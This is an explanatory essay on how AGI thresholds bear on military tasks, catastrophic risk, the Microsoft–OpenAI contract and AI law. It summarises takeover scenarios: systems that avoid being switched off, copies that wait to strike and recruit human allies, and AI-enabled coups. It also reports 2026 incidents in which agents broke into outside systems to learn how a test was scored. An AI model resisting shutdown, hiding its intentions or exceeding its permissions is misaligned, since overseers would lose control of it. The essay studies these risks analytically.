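The table sorts the six tasks by what limits them now and what would limit them if expert thinking became almost free. It also includes weapons production, which matters most in long wars. The sorting is rough because hardly anyone has measured these limits outside cyber operations.

| Task | Main limit now | Main limit with cheap expert cognition |
|---|---|---|
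| Cyber operations | Cognition | Access to the target, and political will |
| Intelligence analysis | Cognition | Missing or false evidence |
| Planning | Cognition | Trained troops and knowledge of the enemy |
| Weapons design | Cognition and testing time | Testing and production time |
| Command | Information from the front | Information and political will |
| Logistics | Materiel and geography | Materiel and geography |
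| Weapons production | Materiel and production time | Materiel and production time |

Gubrud's claim is strongest for cyber operations and intelligence analysis, where AI could make a difference within months. It is weakest for logistics and production, unless AI also makes ships, robots and factories much cheaper.

Political will could matter even if a country overcame every other limit. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. In such a contest, the side willing to take the greater risk can prevail over a stronger opponent. AI could advise a government on how much risk to take, but it couldn't make the country's leaders or citizens willing to take it.

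## What part does the threshold play in arguments about catastrophic risk?

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of AI altogether, or that a few people could use it to control everyone else. They often call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent loss of power. AGI comes up in most discussions of this danger, but the arguments assume very different things about what AI can do, and some apply to systems well short of AGI.

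### Takeover by misaligned AI

A misaligned system behaves in ways its designers didn't intend because of a problem with its objectives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined whether such systems might take power from people. He considered systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
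- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained power over people or lost it.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but its model of the world is a Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request doesn't meet the second condition if it isn't using the plan to achieve anything.

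The three conditions matter together because power helps with almost any objective. If a company told an AI system to maximise sales over the next five years, the system would sell nothing once someone switched it off. A plan that prevents this would therefore serve the objective, even though nobody asked for it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up.

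None of this requires AGI, as Carlsmith says explicitly. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for the danger. A system that was superb at hacking and persuasion could meet his conditions even if it couldn't edit a video or keep accounts. The systems of late 2026 may be close to meeting the first condition in mathematics, although the best of them still fails most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

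In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. His original estimate included a 65 per cent chance that systems meeting his conditions would be feasible by then. If he had been certain they would be feasible, that estimate would have risen only to about 8 per cent (5 divided by 0.65). Most of his doubt concerned later steps, such as whether developers would deploy systems that seek power and whether people could correct the problem in time.

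### Many copies of a human-level system

Holden Karnofsky's argument depends much more on general ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. It would need only enough copies, each able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. He considers whether they would win, leaving aside why they might attack.

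The number of copies could be large because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for about 300 million years, or roughly 300 million copies for a year, which is equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

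The following example uses a much smaller training run than those figures describe. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips then perform about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If each token (a word or part of one) takes 4 × 10^11 operations and each copy of the model produces 10 tokens a second, a copy uses 4 × 10^12 operations a second. The same chips could therefore run about 14 million copies at once. If the copies ran around the clock, they would run for as many hours each week as 60 million people work in 40-hour weeks.

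This calculation leaves out several things that reduce how much work the copies can do. Chips that generate text often have to wait for data from memory, so they perform fewer useful operations than they do in training, and they also have to store each copy's working text. The model's attention mechanism relates each new token to earlier ones, so it needs more computing per token as the text of a long project grows. The calculation also leaves out reliability. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, 14 million copies do the work of 1.4 million that succeed every time.

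The largest uncertainty is how much computing a system needs to match a person. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives several estimates, which the table applies to the same chips. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

| Basis for one copy | Operations per second | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 × 10^12 | 14 million |
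| Aguirre's figure for Llama 405B | 3 × 10^14 | 190,000 |
| Aguirre's figure for the original GPT-4 | 3 × 10^15 | 19,000 |
| Aguirre's figure for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles | 10^20 | Less than 1 |

The GPT-4 figure is probably a mistake. It is based on 560 trillion operations per token, which would mean 280 trillion active parameters at the usual two operations per parameter. Aguirre himself says that models have up to trillions of parameters. If the intended number was 560 billion operations, GPT-4 would need about as much computing as the model in the example.

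The estimate for o3 is a more serious challenge. Aguirre thinks the model used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle, which takes a competent person 10 to 100 seconds. At that rate, all the company's chips couldn't run a single copy at human speed. The computation needed is falling quickly, but even if it fell fourfold every year, the same chips would run only about 600 copies after five years. A company could run millions of human-level workers only if each could do hard tasks without such long reasoning.

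Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If every copy loses track of a project after two days, adding more copies may not enable them to run a secret campaign for a year. Large numbers make secrecy harder. If each of 14 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan on a given day, there would be about 14 leaks a day. The copies could reduce this risk by sharing the plan with only a few others, but then they would lose much of the advantage of numbers.

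### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. They start by noting that governments and companies need people. Workers earn most of the income in the American economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments tax those workers and recruit soldiers and officials from among them. Voting and boycotts also give people influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think this mutual dependence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

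Their closest precedent is the rentier state, whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Because it needs its citizens' taxes less, it can give less weight to their wishes and spend the money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. It could give everyone a generous income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

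The argument that people could lose influence as AI replaces their work depends on general AI more than any other argument about catastrophic risk does. It also depends on adoption, because an AI that could do every job would not weaken workers' influence much if employers didn't use it. Replacing only office workers would not eliminate that influence either. If cognitive work became plentiful while physical work stayed scarce, physical workers could earn most of the income, and the government would then depend heavily on their taxes. But workers' influence can shrink long before it disappears, so there is no single point at which this danger begins.

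Norway is a reason to doubt that revenue alone decides how a government behaves, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a state that doesn't need its citizens for this work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs may strike, protest or elect politicians who restrict AI. Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe about a technology, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. The expectation of AGI might therefore cause great upheaval before anyone has built it, and perhaps even if nobody ever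 does.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect firms and countries that keep people in charge to lose out to those that don't, and AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would have its best chance early, while AI still did a small share of the work. Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely but doesn't show that the opposition would win. He says his historical examples are mainly aids to thinking about what might happen.

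### Power without other people's cooperation

People who try to seize power illegally usually need thousands of others to obey them. In 1920, a general strike helped end the Kapp putsch in Germany within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. AI could remove both obstacles if it replaced the strikers and the soldiers.

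In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Someone might also hide such a loyalty in systems that a whole government relies on.

Making AI obey its owners, the usual remedy for misalignment, adds to the danger here because a perfectly obedient drone would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Aguirre similarly argues that many of the risks would remain even if developers solved the alignment problem.

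To stage a coup, a small group would need AI to replace the people able to stop it, such as soldiers, police officers and the engineers who run communications networks. It wouldn't need AI that could do most paid work. Some of those people's jobs are physical, so a group whose AI could only do desk work would still depend on human troops or robots. General ability would matter more after the coup, when the group had to keep hospitals, power stations and ports running despite a strike.

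### Misuse by people who lack expertise

Few people have the skill to carry out a highly destructive attack, and very few of those want to. Suppose 30,000 people know how to carry out a particular attack and one person in a million would be willing to. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If AI gave the same skill to 300 million people, the expected number would be 300.

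These numbers are invented, and they leave out AI companies' safeguards, the work of the police, and the need for materials and practice. The laboratory trial with beginners suggests that practice is especially hard to replace. Cybercrime needs less physical skill. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre imagines a criminal gang using AGI to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once.

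Misuse is the catastrophic risk that depends least on the AGI threshold. The person misusing the AI supplies the goal and can do the physical work, so the AI may need expert knowledge of only one dangerous subject. This is partly why AI companies set separate capability thresholds for biology and cyber operations.

The table compares what the arguments require.

| Danger | What AI must be able to do | Whose goals cause the harm | Does it need general AI? |
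|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, Carlsmith | Outperform the best people at some powerful tasks, and plan strategically | The AI's | No |
| Takeover, Karnofsky | Do almost anything a remote worker can, in very many copies | The AI's | Yes |
| Gradual loss of influence | Replace people in most work, government and armed forces | Nobody's in particular | Yes, and widespread adoption |
| Seizure of power by a few | Replace the people who could stop them | The group's | Not entirely |
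| Misuse | Supply expertise in one dangerous field | The user's | No |

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre accepts that AGI is a vague term and proposes that the letters stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the danger comes from systems with high levels of all three. AlphaFold is highly capable, but only at one task. A chatbot that waits for step-by-step instructions may be general and knowledgeable but has little autonomy. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A system that combined all three could pursue its own plans in any field better than the people trying to supervise it.

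Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI", which leaves out at least one of the three properties or keeps it at a level people can control. The Future of Life Institute has proposed using the same properties to sort AI systems into risk tiers, with stricter rules for higher tiers. This approach is more useful to a regulator than a single threshold because it suggests what developers could change to make a system safer.

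The three properties are hard to separate in practice, though. Anyone with access to a general, capable model can add a harness that lets it act for hours without supervision, so a tool can become an agent without further training. The combination describes the systems in the takeover arguments well, but a model could give a murderer expert advice without being autonomous or general.

### Harm below the threshold

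In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Some of the agents broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to stay within set limits. METR investigated one of the attacks and thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

The agents were not AGI by METR's definition or the Charter's, so a law or safety policy that took effect only when a system could do most economically valuable work would not have applied to them. Aguirre's approach fits them better, since they combined considerable skill at hacking with enough autonomy to use it over many steps.

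The incidents are weaker evidence of a future AI takeover. Breaking into a company to learn about a test resembles the behaviour Carlsmith describes, in which a system gains access to something to help it achieve another objective. But a system can do this without planning to keep power over people, and the testers had assigned the agents hacking tasks. The damage was also far from catastrophic.

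### General AI that couldn't take over

A system could also pass an economic test and be poorly suited to taking over. Specialised programs could translate, keep accounts, read scans and write reports better than people. Together they might do most cognitive work, even if none had objectives beyond its current task. Carlsmith gives several reasons why an automated economy might rely on such programs. Many tasks don't seem to need strategic planning, specialised systems are often more efficient, and companies may avoid agents that plan because such agents are dangerous.

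He nevertheless expects strong incentives to build planners, because planning is useful, and he thinks it may also develop as a by-product of training more sophisticated systems. How much planning a system needs to reach the threshold depends on the definition. The Charter requires high autonomy, and METR's definition includes projects that last months, which would be very hard to complete without planning. Programs that make no long-term plans could much more easily meet a definition that counts short tasks separately. Even a planner that meets METR's definition might pursue only the goals its users give it and accept being switched off.

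Lack of access could also prevent a takeover. A very capable system on a computer with no outside connection can do little unless it persuades someone to help or finds a flaw in its confinement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can limit a system's power even if they can't limit its intelligence. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, as security engineers do with ordinary software. They also expect companies to test systems on unimportant work first, where dangerous behaviour would show up before it could do much harm.

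In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares AI systems that wanted to take over with rebels who avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can win together. If he is right, good behaviour on unimportant work would be weak evidence of how the systems would behave once they had more power. He also expects them to find human allies who could rent servers for them, so switching off a few data centres might not stop them.

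The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Dangerous behaviour appeared while the stakes were fairly low, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the limits on access failed at companies that understood the systems better than almost anyone, and later systems may be better at hiding their behaviour.

Companies will also give up more by restricting AI's access as it becomes more useful. A company can test a hacking model on an isolated network, but it can't use an AI bookkeeper without letting it see the accounts, or an AI manager without letting it spend money. If a system passed an economic test, thousands of employers would have a reason to give it passwords, budgets and machinery. It would need these to take power, although passing the test would not give it a reason to do so.

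## Who decides that the threshold has been crossed, and what depends on it?

From 2019 to 2026, a declaration that AGI had arrived would have changed what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology, because the two companies had put an AGI clause in their contract. Before dropping the clause in April 2026, they changed the test for AGI, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen if it had.

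### "Pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the deal excluded AGI, reportedly to prevent Microsoft from misusing it.

In the announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract set a different standard. It later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and its definition is almost word for word the Charter's, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which reproduces a report by The Verge. A system that did most jobs somewhat better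 than the people who hold them would have met the contract's standard without being a world expert in anything.

The decision belonged to OpenAI, whose website still stated in 2024 that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", as Fortune (2024) reports. According to Fortune (2025), the AGI clause gave OpenAI a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

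Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had his own reason to want an early decision that AGI had been reached. His lawsuit accuses the company of abandoning its non-profit mission and seeks up to $134 billion, GeekWire reports. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), the suit also claims that GPT-4 and two later versions were already a form of AGI. If they were, Microsoft's licence should not have covered them.

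### A test of $100 billion in profits

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete test for AGI in 2023. According to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the Charter-style definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

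The number came from OpenAI's unusual structure at the time, which capped investors' earnings. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and not "terribly constraining", according to GeekWire's account of the court documents. The profit test protected investors because OpenAI couldn't withdraw its best technology until it had technology that could generate enough profit to pay them in full.

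The $100 billion profit test was a poor measure of what AI can do, because profit depends on competition as well as ability. If three companies had equally capable systems and cut their prices until they barely covered their costs, it is possible that none would ever make $100 billion, even if the systems did most of the world's office work.

The word "able" also left room for argument. The test required only the ability to earn the money, so OpenAI could have claimed to pass it based on a forecast, years before earning $100 billion. The company lost about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then earned $20 billion a year, its profits would total $100 billion at the end of 2033.

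### The expert panel

OpenAI reopened the contract in 2025 because it wanted to become a more conventional company, a change for which it needed Microsoft's approval. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The verdict mattered less than before, because Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI. But three things still depended on it:

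- Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host the service through which programmers use OpenAI's models, until AGI.

The panel could only confirm or reject a declaration by OpenAI, so without one it could not act, however capable the models were. The companies also didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would apply or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone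 as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

Large sums depended on the panel's verdict. Suppose OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of them. A verdict six months earlier would have saved OpenAI $5 billion and cost Microsoft the same. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a contractual threshold may reward delay, ambiguity and shifting definitions. That fits Microsoft's interest, but OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict. An independent panel was a sensible way to settle this conflict, though without published criteria nobody could have checked whether it had judged correctly.

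### Dates instead of a threshold

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their terms had not changed. Two months later, they removed AGI from the contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break their agreement.

Under terms published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. There is no panel any more, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) points out.

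| Period | Test | Judge | Why the companies replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Too vague for a contract worth billions |
| From 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to make about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | OpenAI needed approval for its new structure |
| From October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds |
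| From April 2026 | None, only dates and a cap on payments | Nobody | Still in force |

The first reason in the table is the most likely explanation, though neither company has confirmed it. The new terms depend on dates and financial figures, which anyone can check. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here, this did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, a formal declaration that AGI had been reached would have gone to the panel.

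### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter still contains another commitment that depends on AGI. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The aim was to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

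The Charter doesn't specify whose estimate of that chance counts. In 2026, some forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought AGI would probably arrive before 2028, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put it decades later. OpenAI could therefore cite a credible forecast for either answer. It would also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to qualify for help.

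The trigger can also fail when several companies are close together. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that one of three equally advanced companies will build AGI within two years. Each company has a 20 per cent chance of being first, so none meets the trigger, even though the promise was meant to prevent exactly this kind of race.

OpenAI has also changed its view of AGI's arrival. In March 2025, it described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If so, no single moment counts as the rival's "success", and two competent judges could disagree about whether that success was two years away or already past.

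### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies now base most of their safety rules on specific abilities. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas of risk. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It is High in cyber operations if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is High in AI research if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

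None of these levels requires the AI to do most paid work, but the ones for AI research come closest to a general threshold. In 2025, Anthropic set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which applies the idea of the drop-in remote worker to one job at one employer.

Narrower thresholds are easier to test, but the results can still be uncertain. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had established that its model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but they acted because they couldn't rule it out. This is a sensible response to an uncertain result, but it would be hard to copy with AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, couldn't have ended a revenue share as a precaution without one of them losing money.

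The conflict of interest remains. The company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and faces a delay if its model fails. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Aguilera Briones's audit records who wrote a definition and who may change it, and here the company would be listed for both.

### Thresholds in law

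Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on quantities that don't require a judgement about intelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act compares models with other AI, which avoids the question of what counts as human-level. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can change the number or designate a model that falls below it.

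California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

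6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

The model would be just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Its developer would know this before training began, which is the main advantage of such a rule.

But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its abilities, and the relation keeps changing. If training efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, abilities that take 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in a little over two years. A later developer could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching California's threshold. Under a revenue threshold, a start-up with billions in investment but no sales would escape the heaviest duties.

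### Laws and bills that name AGI

An earlier version of the US defence act for 2026 defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", but the final text mentions AGI without defining it, according to Lawfare. Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill, *S. 2604*, in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the act provides for a similar body, called the AI Futures Steering Committee.

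The word "potential" would have made that test very loose, since almost any model might match people after enough further training. Leaving out the definition probably does little harm, because the committee can do its required work without deciding whether any system is AGI. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee has to meet every quarter, study where AI is heading and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

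The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "artificial superintelligence". The term covers AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and could change itself in ways that might escape human control. Most writers would call that level of performance AGI, so a system could be superintelligent under the bill without outperforming people.

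### Should people stop using the term?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term "AGI" makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They say it creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. They also say it encourages "generality debt", because a team that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what the system is for, who needs it and how to tell whether it works. They would rather have many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

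The history of the Microsoft clause supports the first point. Two well-advised companies used the term AGI for seven years, but had to define it first by a figure for total profits and then by a secret set of criteria. The second point is a stronger objection to using AGI as a research goal than to using it as a description. A hospital that wants to detect tumours gains nothing from aiming at AGI, but a government planning for the loss of office jobs needs a way to describe AI that can do most of them.

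The term AGI is worth keeping as a rough marker mainly because people can use it to plan without agreeing on a date. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Altman said in 2024 that people will probably not agree on "the month or even the year" in which AGI arrives. Such disagreement would make a contract unworkable, but a committee can still plan ahead. For example, the Pentagon's committee has the task of developing policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain, and that work has to start before anyone can say exactly when AGI will arrive.

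### One general line or several narrow ones

| Line | Can people measure it? | Who has an interest in the verdict? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in the Charter's sense | Not without an agreed list of tasks and a way to weight them | Investors, partners and the developer | Dangerous skills that arrive earlier |
| Specific dangerous abilities | Partly, with expert tests | The developer, which usually runs them | Dangers nobody listed, and broad economic effects |
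| Training compute | Yes, from the developer's records | Developers just above the line | Efficient models, and gains from better harnesses |
| Revenue | Yes, from accounts | Companies near the limit | Capable developers with few sales |

Narrow thresholds protect people only against the dangers they list, and companies can remove dangers from the list. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but the company removed it in 2025 and chose to handle it through its rules for users. Narrow thresholds could also miss the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI took over most paid work without helping anyone build a weapon, these thresholds would not require any company to stop.

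A general threshold could in principle detect that change, if someone with no stake in the result measured it. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once agents passed for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Employers would be good judges, because they would care about the work and have nothing to gain from the verdict. But to get a result, someone would have to deceive thousands of employers in hundreds of occupations.

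Altman and Brockman now want a series of general thresholds above human level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they propose AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Several steps are more useful for safety than one because each gives people a chance to check the previous one. But the companies would need a way to measure how far a system exceeds people. They would find it harder to agree on a measure than OpenAI and Microsoft did, because competitors would have to accept the same one and each would know which version would let it continue development.
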